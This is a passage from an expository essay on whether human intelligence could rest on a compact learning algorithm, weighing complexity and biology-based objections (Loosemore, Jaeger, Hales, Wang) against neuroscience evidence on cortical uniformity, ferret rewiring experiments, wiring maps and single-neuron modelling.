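From 0.3, the rule gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then 0.9943, and the values keep jumping about without settling down. Suppose we measure the starting value slightly wrongly, as 0.300001. After ten steps the true value is 0.0434 and our prediction is 0.0430, which is still good. After twenty steps the true value is 0.942 and our prediction is 0.033, which is useless. The error roughly doubles at each step, so twenty steps multiply it by about a million. Even if we knew the starting value to fifteen decimal places, we could predict only about fifty steps.

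Mathematicians call this behaviour chaos. Landgrebe and Smith describe something similar when they say that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail, because its results "deviate exponentially from reality".

Now suppose we don't care about predicting this particular sequence and only want another that behaves the same way. The failed prediction is such a sequence, because almost any starting value gives one that, in the long run, spends about a fifth of its time below 0.1 and about a fifth above 0.9, and jumps around in between just as irregularly.

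One person can't predict another's thoughts for more than a moment, but that doesn't make the first person less intelligent than the second. The problem that Landgrebe and Smith describe would arise for an engineer trying to predict what a particular person will say next Tuesday, but it might not arise for one building a machine that can hold a sensible conversation. Rapaport says much the same about turbulence, the irregular swirling of fluids, which is one of Landgrebe and Smith's main examples. Even if we can't calculate a turbulent flow, we may be able to produce similar behaviour in another way, as anyone does by stirring a cup of coffee briskly.

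The equation is a much easier case than a brain. Its next value depends only on the present one, and its long-run averages are well behaved, so it has two of the properties that Landgrebe and Smith say brains lack. We also had its rule from the start, and nobody has the rule for a brain. The example therefore shows that "we can't build one" doesn't follow from "we can't predict it", but it doesn't answer question 2, whether people could find the program with feasible effort.

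### Loosemore's complex systems problem

Richard Loosemore, a researcher who argued about AGI on mailing lists in the 2000s, also thinks that intelligence is a complex system, but he draws a different conclusion. *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (Loosemore, 2006) sets out his argument, which concerns how the parts of a system relate to its overall behaviour. Connecting many simple units that adapt and send one another messages usually produces chaos or a system that gets stuck. But some of these systems show orderly large-scale patterns that nobody seems able to derive from the units' rules.

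He illustrates this with the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of squares, each alive or dead, and every square has eight neighbours. At each step, a live square survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three are. All other squares are dead at the next step. Three live squares in a row turn into a column of three, then back into a row, and so on for ever. One pattern of five live squares, the glider, reappears after four steps one square further along a diagonal, so it moves across the grid even though the rules contain nothing about movement.

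Conway wrote the rules of Life, yet he wrongly suspected that no pattern could grow without limit, and he offered a small prize to anyone who could settle the matter. In 1970 a team at MIT disproved this by finding a "gun", a pattern that emits a new glider every thirty steps. Loosemore claims that no set of equations will ever take the rules of Life as input and give all such patterns as output, so people have to run the game to find them.

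Loosemore thinks that designers of AGI ignore how rarely the large-scale behaviour of a complex system resembles its small-scale mechanism. They notice that intelligent people reason in a certain way, for instance by weighing evidence roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, so they build a machine whose smallest parts follow the same rule and assume that the whole will behave like the parts. He expects such a machine to work well on a few neat problems but gradually stop working as it tries to learn about the world for itself. He also suspects that a working design may need a few odd mechanisms that make no sense in terms of thoughts or concepts, and that nobody could discover these by reasoning about what intelligence ought to be.

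None of this means that AGI is impossible. Loosemore asks himself whether he is saying that nobody can build one and answers "NO!" Landgrebe and Smith say that we can't build the brain's equal because we can't model the brain, whereas Loosemore says that we have to find the right parts by experiment because we can't derive them from the behaviour we want. *The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto* (Loosemore, 2013) describes how this might work. Instead of refining one model at a time, researchers would write software that generates large families of models and compare how the different mechanisms behave. The manifesto also makes the more modest claim that human minds are "almost certainly" complex in part.

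One reply is that programmers already face this problem. Nobody can prove a large program correct by reading it, but people still write useful ones by testing them and fixing what breaks. Loosemore would answer that the designers of ordinary software know roughly what each part contributes, and that intelligence may not have parts that can be understood this way.

The Game of Life suggests a better reply. People found gliders by experiment, then began to use them as components, and enthusiasts have since designed patterns that work as complete Turing machines. They did this without a general theory of what the rules can produce, because once they had a few reliable parts, they could reason about those instead. A gap between small rules and large behaviour may therefore require trial and error early in a design but not throughout.

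Machine learning offers another way across the gap, because a learning rule adjusts the parts toward the behaviour the engineer wants, so nobody has to derive or guess them. Engineers also choose between network designs largely by trying them, which is close to what Loosemore recommended. His criticism applies much more to researchers who expect to deduce the design of a mind from first principles than to those who train thousands of networks and keep whatever works.

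His position is also hard to test. He predicts that researchers who ignore the problem will make progress in narrow areas, fail to join the pieces together, and tell themselves that AI is just harder than they thought. In 2006 that fairly described the field's first fifty years, but slow computers and scarce data would have produced the same history. *Over the Edge of Chaos?* (2026) applies the idea of complexity to the machines themselves. It proposes a framework in which too much complexity could limit how far AI systems improve with scale, and a method for monitoring their stability. Measurements could provide evidence against such a limit, so this claim is easier to test than his.

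### Organisms and what matters to them

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the biologist Johannes Jaeger (2023) draws on biology to answer Dreyfus's question of how anything comes to be relevant. He lists seven abilities that make up general intelligence, and thinks people can at least partly formalise three of them, namely reasoning, problem-solving and learning. The other four are using common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, coping with ambiguous situations, and finding new ways to represent what one knows. He holds that algorithms can't have these four abilities, however large the algorithms get, because they aren't alive.

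He begins with the single cell, which makes its own parts. Its enzymes help produce the proteins, fats and DNA it is built from. These maintain the conditions inside the cell that the enzymes need to fold and work, so the parts depend on one another. This arrangement falls apart unless the cell keeps maintaining it, so the cell has a goal, to stay alive, which nobody gave it. Food and poison matter to the cell because of that goal.

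Jaeger argues that an algorithm has only the goals that people give it. Even a language model that learns from huge amounts of text does so because somebody set it the task of completing text. People can also store, erase and reload the model without changing how it works, so nothing is at stake for it. Computer engineers deliberately keep software separate from hardware, whereas in a cell the two produce each other, with DNA encoding the machinery that reads it.

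Jaeger then borrows a distinction between small and large worlds from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, every possible problem is already well defined. Chess is a small world because its rules fix every position and every legal move. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and they have to work out what a problem is before they can solve it. Jaeger argues that no algorithm can do this in general. It would need a defined set of possibilities to search for what is relevant, but it couldn't define that set without already knowing what is relevant.

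He concedes that algorithms beat people at many well-defined tasks. He also sees no reason why a computer couldn't simulate a self-producing system, and notes that people have done it with grids much like the Game of Life. But his main claim is that a simulated agent only mimics a real one. He also cites mathematical arguments that any simulation of an organism must be incomplete, though he doesn't go through them. He expects that if anybody ever creates AGI, it will come from a biological laboratory.

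The most serious difficulty for Jaeger is that he makes having one's own goals part of the definition of general intelligence. If general intelligence is judged by the intellectual work a system can do, the origin of its goals matters less. An employee may solve a vague and difficult problem that somebody else chose, and the solution is no worse for that. Jaeger can reply that the employee still has to choose smaller goals along the way and notice when the original question was a bad one. That is true, but he then needs to show that a machine can't do these things if its first goal comes from outside, and the origin of that goal doesn't prove that it can't.

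Jaeger's regress about relevance has a similar weakness, because bacteria avoid it. A swimming bacterium detects whether food has recently become more concentrated. If it has, the bacterium tends to keep going, and otherwise it tumbles and changes direction. It doesn't search through everything that might be relevant, because evolution has given it a mechanism that responds to a few things and ignores the rest. A programmer could write that mechanism in a few lines. Jaeger would say that the food means nothing to the program, and he may be right. But he used the regress to argue that algorithms can't pick out what is relevant, and this one would pick out the same things as the bacterium.

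It is also not obvious that every algorithm is confined to a small world. A robot with a camera receives partial and misleading information, just as an animal does. Jaeger answers that the robot's world consists only of the camera's numbers in a format fixed by its designers, and that any pattern it discovers was already present in the data. But the laws of planetary motion were already present in the astronomer Tycho Brahe's tables in the same sense, and people still regard Johannes Kepler's working them out as a discovery.

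If Jaeger is right, algorithms will continue to do badly on problems that are ill defined or call for a new way of looking at them, no matter how much they improve elsewhere. People can test this prediction, unlike the claim about what is truly an agent.

### Simulated fire and simulated thought

Colin Hales, an engineer and neuroscientist, gives the simplest version of the complaint about mimicry in *The modern phlogiston*, a short essay in The Conversation. The title refers to a substance that chemists once believed burning things released. A computer that runs a perfect model of fire doesn't burst into flames, and a trainee pilot who flies from Melbourne to London in a simulator is still in Melbourne afterwards. Hales asks why anyone expects a computed model of a brain to be different, and says that no other science has ever expected a model to be the thing it models. He would rather build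 artificial brain tissue that reproduces the brain's physics, including its electromagnetic fields.

Rapaport replies that some simulations are the real thing, and that this can happen when the thing simulated consists of information. If a computer simulates a pocket calculator and adds 3 and 1, the answer is a real 4 that you can use to pay a bill. A simulated chess game is a game of chess. Fire is different because we want heat from it, and calculating heat doesn't produce any. The flight simulator doesn't carry anybody to London, but if the pilot uses its computer to work out a route, a real aeroplane could use that route.

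So Hales's analogy depends on whether thinking is more like burning or more like adding, and the analogy itself doesn't establish which. For intellectual work, adding seems the better comparison, because a valid proof produced by a simulated mathematician is valid regardless of what the mathematician is made of. Hales has a stronger case if "thinking" includes conscious experience, which might depend on the physics in a way that proofs don't.

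Hales also mentions electromagnetic fields. If the fields in brain tissue influence which neurons fire, a model that left them out might give wrong answers, and engineers would need a more detailed simulation that included them. To show that no simulation could be enough, Hales would also need to show that the effects of the fields can't be calculated. Fire and flight don't support that claim, since engineers calculate the behaviour of both.

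### Exact steps without an algorithm for the problem

The AI researcher Pei Wang takes a position between the two camps. He thinks that ordinary computers can be intelligent and that intelligence isn't algorithmic. These claims are compatible because they refer to different levels of the same machine.

In computer science, an algorithm for a problem uses the same procedure for every instance. If you give a sorting program the same list of names twice, it will take the same steps and return the same result, whatever it has done in the meantime. In *Case-by-Case Problem Solving*, Wang contrasts this with a system that has no such procedure for a problem and handles each case as it comes, using whatever knowledge and time it has.

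Looking for lost keys is an everyday example of something nobody has an algorithm for. You try your coat first because the keys are often there, then remember that you came in through the kitchen, then give up and borrow a spare set because you are late. If you lose the keys again next week, you will search differently, partly because of what happened this time. A computer could search in a similar way by giving each possible place a score, always looking next in the place with the highest score, and changing the scores whenever it learned something. Every step would be an exact instruction, but the program would contain no fixed procedure for finding keys, and the order of the search would depend on the machine's whole history.

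Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson argue in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?* that each small step in human problem-solving may follow an algorithm, but the way the steps join up depends on circumstances that rarely or never repeat. They criticize mainstream AI for following Marr's scheme too faithfully, by first defining a problem as a function from inputs to outputs and then looking for the procedure that computes it. They think this has hurt even machine learning, because researchers usually treat learning as a repeatable procedure separate from the rest of what the system does.

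Wang and colleagues anticipate the objection that the whole machine still runs an algorithm, because it would do exactly the same things if you restored its memory to an earlier state and gave it the same inputs at the same moments. They allow that someone could stretch the word "algorithm" to cover such a process, but then the system would use a new algorithm every time it met the same problem, and each algorithm would apply only once. They argue that an intelligent system would still be a system, "and a system is not an algorithm", even if human intelligence turned out to rest on a small set of exact algorithms, which they accept is possible.

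This dispute is partly about words, but it affects the other arguments. Dreyfus could be right that experts follow no rules for driving or conversation, even if every neuron follows a rule that a computer could copy. Someone can answer yes to question 1, since a computer can run the whole process, and still deny that there is an algorithm for being intelligent in the way there is one for sorting names. The charge of an "algorithm mindset" is then fair against researchers who look for the procedure that solves each problem, but not against those who look for exact mechanisms from which flexible behaviour might develop.

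Wang's distinction also limits what a hardness proof can show, because a system that handles only the cases it meets, and sometimes fails, isn't meant to solve every instance quickly. *Solving a Problem With or Without a Program* (2013) presents a reasoning system built on this principle. The system can tackle a particular case of a problem even when it has no program for that problem, and the paper credits it with human-like creativity and flexibility. These qualities make the system less predictable. Nobody can say in advance how long it will take on a problem or whether it will succeed, and its answer may change from one day to the next.

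## Brain experiments on cortical uniformity

If every area of the cortex learns in the same way, understanding how one small patch learns would explain most of the rest. But if each area has its own procedure, researchers would have to find dozens of them, and a short description of human intelligence (question 3) would be much less likely. The genome's size can't settle which is true, but experiments can get closer, because surgeons can reroute signals from one sense to the part of the cortex that normally handles another and see what develops there.

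### What the areas might have in common

In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all of the neocortex works on a single principle. Its areas look much alike under a microscope, with the same basic layers and similar types of cell, so he suggested that they do much the same thing to whatever signals reach them. On this view, visual cortex handles vision only because it receives signals from the eyes. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *The atoms of neural computation*, describe the classic version as a single repeated "canonical" circuit that filters signals and adapts to them. They add that nearly four decades later neuroscientists still hadn't agreed whether such a circuit exists.

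Jeff Hawkins popularised the idea outside neuroscience with his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. He also proposed that the repeated circuit memorises sequences of patterns and predicts what comes next. The same circuit would predict the next note of a familiar tune in one area of the cortex and the feel of a door handle in another.

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone whether the brain might use a small number of algorithms for most of its important functions. Marblestone called this an open question and distinguished three things that areas of the cortex might share (*A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky*, 2016).

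If cortical areas share a computation, they all process their signals in the same way from moment to moment. If they share a learning rule, they all change their connections in the same way in response to experience, but they may end up doing different things, as two artificial networks do when the same training code runs on photographs and on speech. If they share only a communication interface, they exchange signals in the same form but may differ in their circuits, in how they learn and in what they compute, just as a printer and a camera can plug into the same socket on a computer.

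Marblestone thought that a common computation was the least plausible of these and a common interface the most plausible. He said that Hawkins's theory mixes a common computation with a common learning rule. The compact-algorithm view needs only a common learning rule. If cortical areas share only an interface, each could have its own learning rule.

He also told Karnofsky that "small" might mean "20 things, not 1 thing". Even if the cortex has one learning rule, structures such as the basal ganglia and the hippocampus may have their own procedures. He would still count 20 or 30 as small, because neuroscientists could hope to understand all of them and how they interact.

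### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

The best-known evidence for uniformity comes from ferrets, which are born with very immature brains. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the surgery, which leaves the cortex itself intact. Soon after birth, surgeons damage a midbrain structure where many fibres from the eyes normally end, and cut the fibres that carry sound to the auditory part of the thalamus. Fibres from the eyes then grow into the auditory thalamus, which passes their signals along its usual route to auditory cortex.

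Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, compared how neurons are arranged in the primary visual cortex of three normal ferrets and the auditory cortex of four rewired ones. In normal primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, each neuron responds best to edges at a particular angle. Neurons that respond best to the same angle sit together in patches, and in places the patches meet around a point like slices of a pie.

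The rewired neurons were as selective about angle as neurons in normal visual cortex, and they fired at similar rates, about 14 times a second on average. But the rewired cortex had only 1.1 pie-like centres per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in visual cortex, and its patches were larger and less regular. Its wiring had also changed. A tracer injected at one point spread to about 12 clusters of connected cells, as in visual cortex, compared with only 4 in normal auditory cortex. The rewired clusters were intermediate in size between those in visual and auditory cortex. *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets* (Roe, Pallas and colleagues, 1992), an earlier study, also found normal selectivity for angle and direction, but the neurons responded more weakly, and each responded to a larger part of the scene.

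Neurons can respond to light without being useful to the animal, so researchers also tested behaviour. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes the experiment. The researchers rewired one side of each ferret's brain and trained the animals to go left when they saw a light on the normal side and right when they heard a sound. Then they showed a light that only the rewired side could detect. A ferret that took the signal for a sound should have gone right, but the ferrets went left. The rewired side could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, although its vision was less sharp than normal.

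The researchers then destroyed parts of the pathway to find out which ones the ferrets were using to respond to light. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reports that the ferrets still responded correctly to light after losing the normal visual part of the thalamus on that side. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets' response to light collapsed, but they still responded to sound.

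These results are hard to explain if auditory cortex comes with a fixed procedure that suits only sound. They fit a common learning rule well, because different input led the same tissue to develop different circuits. Yet Makin and Krakauer think people have read far too much into them. They point out that the behavioural test required ferrets to detect a light, a generic task that didn't depend on the newly developed selectivity for angle. Telling stripes apart requires more than detection, but it doesn't test that selectivity either. Makin and Krakauer agree with the original experimenters' more modest conclusion that primary sensory areas perform "certain similar, stereotypical operations" on any input.

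How much the ferrets' poor eyesight matters is unclear. *Cross-Modal Plasticity Results in Increased Inhibition in Primary Auditory Cortical Areas* notes that the rerouted input is sparse and comes from one class of cells in the eye. Even general-purpose cortex would produce poor vision from such limited input. However, the Pallas Lab, run by one of the experimenters, reports that adapting to visual input impaired the rewired cortex's remaining ability to process sound.

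The more serious limit is the narrow range of cortical areas tested. In hamsters, surgeons have also sent visual signals to touch cortex, where neurons developed responses like those in visual cortex. But the primary areas for touch, hearing and vision all have a similar layout. In *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), which accompanied their article, Marcus and colleagues said they knew of no successful attempt to send visual input to an area as different as prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning. In 2023, Makin and Krakauer still called the outcome of such an experiment an open question.

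### Blindness and early brain damage

People born blind provide a more natural test because nobody has rerouted their nerves. Brain scans show activity in their "visual" cortex when they read Braille or listen to complicated sounds. Some read 7.5 Braille characters a second, possibly because the unused cortex has taken on new functions.

In one experiment, researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt the visual cortex of blind people as they read Braille, and their errors doubled. Makin and Krakauer are suspicious of this result because pulses over the hand area of touch cortex did less harm. If visual cortex were only helping to process touch, disrupting it shouldn't do more harm than disrupting touch cortex itself. Later work found that pulses over visual cortex also interfere with blind people's grasp of word meanings, so the Braille errors may have had little to do with touch. Processing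 word meanings would be an even more surprising role for a visual area. But the pulses also affect tissue beyond their target, so the experiments can't establish which area was responsible.

Makin and Krakauer add that most of the effects occur in higher visual areas, some of which also respond to touch in sighted people. One area that responds to moving images, for example, also responds to movement on the skin. Blindness may therefore strengthen signals that were already there. After early deafness, signals from other senses similarly spread into some auditory areas but seem to avoid primary auditory cortex or reach only part of it.

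This weakens the popular claim that one sense can take over another's brain area, but it is much weaker evidence against a common learning rule. In the ferrets, a new bundle of fibres delivered visual signals. A blind person's visual cortex receives input only through the connections it already had from the rest of the brain, and a learning rule can't do much with signals that don't reach the area. Makin and Krakauer's own explanation, that an area applies one computation to several kinds of input, also fits fairly well with the idea that many areas share a computation. They reject the further claim that an area can learn any computation.

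Recovery from strokes around the time of birth is similarly ambiguous evidence. Most children who have one live with lasting disabilities, which we would not expect if any healthy part of the cortex could take over the function of any other. Language is a partial exception. Some children with damage to the left side of the brain, which is usually dominant for language, go on to speak normally. Their scans show language activity in the mirror-image areas on the right, as do those of a person born without a left temporal lobe.

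But the right side also takes part in language in healthy people, and early damage there can impair language too. Language has therefore moved to tissue that was already doing some of the work. A supporter of uniformity can answer that the mirror-image area has the most similar connections, and that large strokes destroy long-distance wiring as well as cortex. If learning depends on receiving the right signals, language should reappear in that mirror-image area.

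In mice, each large whisker has its own small patch of touch cortex. When researchers destroyed one of these patches in adult mice, neurons in neighbouring patches did not switch to the whisker that had lost its patch. Some had already responded to that whisker, and their responses grew stronger only when the researchers plucked the other whiskers, forcing the mouse to rely on it. The ferret surgery, by contrast, works because it takes place before the cortex has developed.

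### Cannell's universal learning machine

Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* builds a theory of the whole brain on evidence of this kind. He contrasts it with the "evolved modularity" view of the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who think the mind contains many specialised programs that evolved for tasks such as recognising faces and choosing mates. Cannell claims that people learn all their significant mental algorithms, and that evolution supplies only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout, and a small library of simple circuits.

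In his terms, an untrained universal learning machine consists of a prior that makes it learn some programs more readily than others, an initial measure of what counts as good, and a learning algorithm that keeps changing the machine's own program to do better by that measure. He compares the cortex to a set of general-purpose processors and the basal ganglia to a central controller that learns to move information between them.

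Cannell's evidence starts with Mountcastle and the ferrets. He adds that blind people can learn a crude form of sight using a device that presents camera images as a pattern on the tongue. Other blind people find their way by clicking and listening to the echoes, and scans of their brains show heavy use of "visual" cortex. Cannell thinks evolution can't have prepared people for either skill, so they must have assembled it from general parts.

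That seems right about the skills. Cannell also accepts that the ferrets' rewired cortex worked less well than normal visual cortex, though he suggests the crude surgery may be to blame. But he claims too much when he says that many different learning algorithms produce the features of cortex if they train on suitable sensory data, and calls this a "computational proof" that the brain has one learning algorithm. If anything, this weakens his case, because if many algorithms lead to the same features, we can't infer from those features which algorithm the brain uses, or whether two areas use the same one.

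Neuroscientists find the same specialised areas in the same places in nearly everyone, and Cannell concedes that this familiar fact seems to favour his opponents. If the cortex started out uniform, we might expect the locations of these areas to differ from person to person.

Literate adults have a patch on the underside of the left hemisphere that responds strongly to written words, and it is in nearly the same place from person to person. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so the patch can't have evolved for reading. Its location probably recurs because that piece of cortex has suitable connections to central vision and to language areas. Recurring locations are therefore good evidence for an inherited wiring plan, but not evidence that each area inherits its own procedure.

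### Differences between areas

Marcus and colleagues argue that the cortex looks uniform mainly because people have not examined it in enough detail. They suggest that it contains a variety of circuits for different jobs, somewhat like the basic instructions of a microprocessor. Their list of ten computations, which they stress is a first guess, includes recognising patterns, holding something in memory for a few seconds, and putting events in order. It also includes variable binding, which means temporarily attaching a particular item to a general role, as when "dog" becomes the subject of a sentence.

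Their evidence for variety is more solid than the list:

- Motor cortex lacks a clear fourth layer, which in sensory areas receives most of the signals from the thalamus.
- Neurons of the main excitatory type in prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many spines, the tiny bumps that receive most of their incoming signals, as those in primary visual cortex.
- In visual cortex, one chemical class makes up about 75% of the inhibitory neurons, which damp down the activity of others. In prefrontal cortex, a different class is the most common.
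- Most excitatory synapses in the cortex weaken briefly when they are used repeatedly, but some in frontal cortex become stronger.

Gene activity also varies between cortical areas, though nearby areas tend to have similar patterns. In 2018, researchers at the Allen Institute sorted about 24,000 cells from the visual cortex and a frontal motor area of mice by which genes were active. Nearly all types of inhibitory neuron occurred in both areas, but most types of excitatory neuron occurred in only one.

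This evidence refutes the idea that cortical areas are identical, which hardly anybody now defends. Steven Byrnes, who accepts cortical uniformity as a first approximation, expects such differences. In *My computational framework for the brain* he compares them to the settings that engineers choose for a learning algorithm. For example, if you have twice seen A, B and C in that order, whether you should expect C the next time you see A and B depends on how regular the world is. The best answer may differ between patches of light and muscle movements, so one algorithm might need different settings in different areas.

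A simple formula shows how much a setting can do. Suppose a group of neurons keeps some fraction *a* of its activity from each moment to the next:

activity now = a × activity before + new input

If *a* is 0.5, a burst of activity of size 1 falls to 0.03 after five steps, so the group mostly tracks what is happening now. If *a* is 0.99, the burst is still at 0.95, and the group works as a short-term memory. An observer could easily list these as two different computations. The synapses in frontal cortex that strengthen with use might raise *a* in this way, and Marcus and colleagues suggest that these synapses help sustain activity there.

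With enough settings, any two procedures count as versions of one, so the strength of this reply depends on how long the list of settings is. Neuroscientists often divide each half of the human cortex into about 180 areas. If every area needed 20 settings with about 1,000 possible values each, the list would take up only 4.5 kilobytes. Byrnes also accepts that the genome specifies a rough wiring diagram. A table of which of the 180 areas connect to which would add another 4 kilobytes, but a diagram covering 5,000 smaller regions would need about 3 megabytes. Byrnes says he doesn't know which estimate is closer to the truth, though he suspects the diagram contributes little to human intelligence.

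Byrnes (2020), in *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity*, also went through the ten computations and argued that one algorithm could do them all. His algorithm builds small models that predict when other models will be active, and it can combine them. For "You jump", a model for "you" predicts a noun, one for "jump" predicts a verb, and a third predicts that a noun followed by a verb will make a sentence. He explains short-term memory as a model that takes a while to fade. This shows that a list of ten abilities doesn't require ten procedures. But Byrnes described his algorithm in words and didn't build it, and he later added a warning that the post contains mistakes.

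### Many reward signals, one way of learning

Marblestone moved some way from the position he had taken with Marcus and Dean. By 2016 he suspected that the brain has at least one very powerful general learning algorithm, something like a biological version of backpropagation, and that much of the brain's variety lies in what this algorithm has to achieve. He set out the idea with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016). The paper proposes that the brain minimises cost functions, which measure how badly something is going, and that these differ between parts of the brain and change as a child develops. It also proposes that learning takes place in circuits already partly arranged to suit the problem.

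A network can learn to do something different under the same learning rule if the cost changes. In the earlier example, the network had a single weight of 0.5 and an input of 2, and the rule raised the weight to 1.3 when the target was 3. If the cost is instead the square of the output, the best output is zero. The slope is then 4, and the same rule with the same step size lowers the weight to 0.1.

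Marblestone restated the proposal in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He said machine learning tends to use mathematically simple goals, such as predicting the next word, while evolution may have built many complicated ones that switch on in different brain areas at different ages and together work as a curriculum. Patel remarked that a reward function can be a single line of code, so a genome could easily hold a thousand of them.

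It is harder to explain how a genome could specify a reward for something that evolution never encountered. Marblestone's answer comes from Byrnes, who divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex, and a part that steers it, mostly in the brainstem and hypothalamus. The steering part has crude senses of its own, and it makes you flinch if something small and dark scuttles towards you. Meanwhile, part of the learning system learns to predict the flinch from all the brain's other information. Eventually the words "there's a spider on your back" are enough to trigger the prediction, and with it the fear, although the genome contains nothing about English. Byrnes thinks that shame and the desire for status may become attached to learned ideas in the same way.

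As evidence, Marblestone cites surveys of the mouse brain that found far more cell types in the regions below the cortex than in the cortex itself. We would expect this if the cortex repeats one design, while the steering regions contain thousands of special-purpose circuits that have to connect correctly without any learning. But those regions also control breathing, temperature, hunger and hormones, which may need many cell types whether or not any of them train the cortex. Marblestone says nobody knows how most of these cells connect or what they do.

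If he is right, there could be a short learning rule in the cortex and a much longer list of things for it to learn from. The list might still be short enough to write down, but people couldn't discover what is on it by studying the cortex alone. Marblestone presents this as a hunch. When Patel asked him whether the cortex has a universal learning algorithm, he answered that "we don't know". He is attracted to the possibility that each area learns to predict any part of its input from any other part. A language model that predicts the next word always works in one direction, whereas such an area could fill in a missing sound from an image as easily as a missing image from a sound.

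### Wiring maps and the experiments still to do

In 2016 Marblestone told Karnofsky that there were "exactly zero" detailed wiring maps that covered several areas of cortex, so nobody could check these theories against the actual circuits. That is no longer quite true, because in April 2025 a consortium called MICrONS published a map of about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, with some 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. Before they sliced and imaged the tissue, the researchers had recorded about 75,000 of its neurons as the mouse watched videos, so they could compare what many of the neurons responded to with how they were connected.

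The map includes primary visual cortex and parts of three neighbouring visual areas. Neurons that responded to similar things were more likely to connect to each other, both within and between areas. A common learning rule would predict this shared wiring tendency. However, all four areas are visual, and even Marcus and colleagues would expect them to have much in common. A comparison with frontal or motor cortex would be a harder test, but the map doesn't cover those areas. In 2024 another team published a map of a similar volume of human temporal cortex, but any difference between the two maps could come from the species rather than the area. Marblestone told Patel that he wants to map an entire mouse brain, which would let researchers compare distant areas in the same animal.

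Even that map would show the wiring at only one moment, which might not reveal the learning rule behind it. One rule can produce very different wiring from different experience, and two rules can produce similar wiring. To test for a common learning rule, researchers would have to watch synapses change. They could give neurons in visual and prefrontal cortex the same pattern of activity and the same chemical reward signals, then measure how much each connection strengthened or weakened. If a single formula with a few adjustable settings fitted both areas, that would be strong evidence for a common rule. If each area needed its own formula, the areas might share only an interface.

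Researchers testing for a common computation would instead measure how trained circuits in each area turn incoming signals into outgoing ones. Two areas could easily pass the test for a common learning rule and fail this one, because the same rule produces different computations when it learns from different data. To test Marblestone's idea about cost functions, researchers would look for areas that learn by the same rule but receive different teaching signals, then switch the signals and see whether what the areas learn changes accordingly.

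The ferret surgery would also be far more informative if someone could make it work with prefrontal cortex. If neurons there became selective for the angle of an edge, it would be hard to argue that frontal and sensory cortex learn in fundamentally different ways. A failure would be weaker evidence, because the visual fibres might not connect properly, or the settings that suit planning might be bad for seeing.

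## How much neural detail matters

Even if researchers found a single learning rule that fitted every area of the cortex, engineers would still have to decide how much of the cell to copy. A synapse changes strength through chains of chemical reactions, and each neuron has thousands of synapses. Engineers may be able to write the rule as a formula and ignore the chemistry. But the chemistry may also affect learning in ways that no short formula captures, and then leaving it out would lose part of the procedure. This is question 4, whether a procedure is the right level of description or whether the physics of cells matters.

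### How much one neuron can do

The units in an artificial network do little more than add up their weighted inputs. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London tried to find out how large a network of these units must be to imitate one cortical neuron. They used a detailed simulation of a large cell from a rat's touch cortex, including its dendrites, the branching fibres that receive signals. They fed random patterns of spikes into the simulated synapses, recorded when the cell fired, and trained artificial networks to predict the firing to the millisecond.

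The researchers began with a much simpler textbook neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. A network with one hidden unit (a unit between input and output) could imitate it. The detailed cortical cell needed a network of seven layers with 128 channels, or sets of units, in each. Given one millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it didn't, this network would assign the first a higher chance of a spike 99% of the time. The abstract of the published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), says the network needs five to eight layers. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a summary from the researchers' own institute in Jerusalem, says that one cortical neuron is equivalent to about 600 to 900 of the simple kind.

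Most of this depth came from a single type of receptor. NMDA receptors let in more current when the voltage around them is already high, so the effect of one synapse depends on whether nearby synapses are active. Two active synapses that would each raise the voltage by 2 millivolts alone might raise it by 7 together if they are on the same branch, but only by 4 if they are far apart. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds, so the order in which signals arrive matters. With these receptors removed from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units predicted the cell just as well.

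Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound, because an undiscovered smaller one might do the same job. Their target was also a simulated neuron rather than a living one. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter, September 17, 2019* (2019), De Schutter, who models neurons at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, said that nobody can reliably measure how a living neuron turns a pattern of signals at its synapses into spikes. He concluded that nobody really knows how accurate such models are. Even if a neuron can respond to random inputs in complicated ways, it may use few of those abilities in a working brain.

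Even if the result holds for living cells, it weakens the compact-algorithm view less than it might seem to. Beniaguev and colleagues propose that only the first layer of the imitation network, which represents the synapses, would change with learning. The deeper layers would stay fixed because they represent the physics of the cell. An engineer could therefore specify them once and reuse them for every neuron of that type. The system might need hundreds of times as much computation to run, but its learning rule would be barely longer.

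### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

Adrian Thompson's experiment at the University of Sussex is a clearer case of a system's physical properties contributing to its computation. For *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Thompson used a chip whose logic cells software can rewire. He let a program imitating natural selection design a circuit to tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone.

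The program started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each specifying the wiring for a 10 by 10 corner of the chip. It loaded each string onto the real chip, played the tones, and scored the string by how much the average output voltage differed between tones. Then it kept the best string, bred 49 new ones from high-scoring parents with a few random mutations, and repeated this for 5,000 generations.

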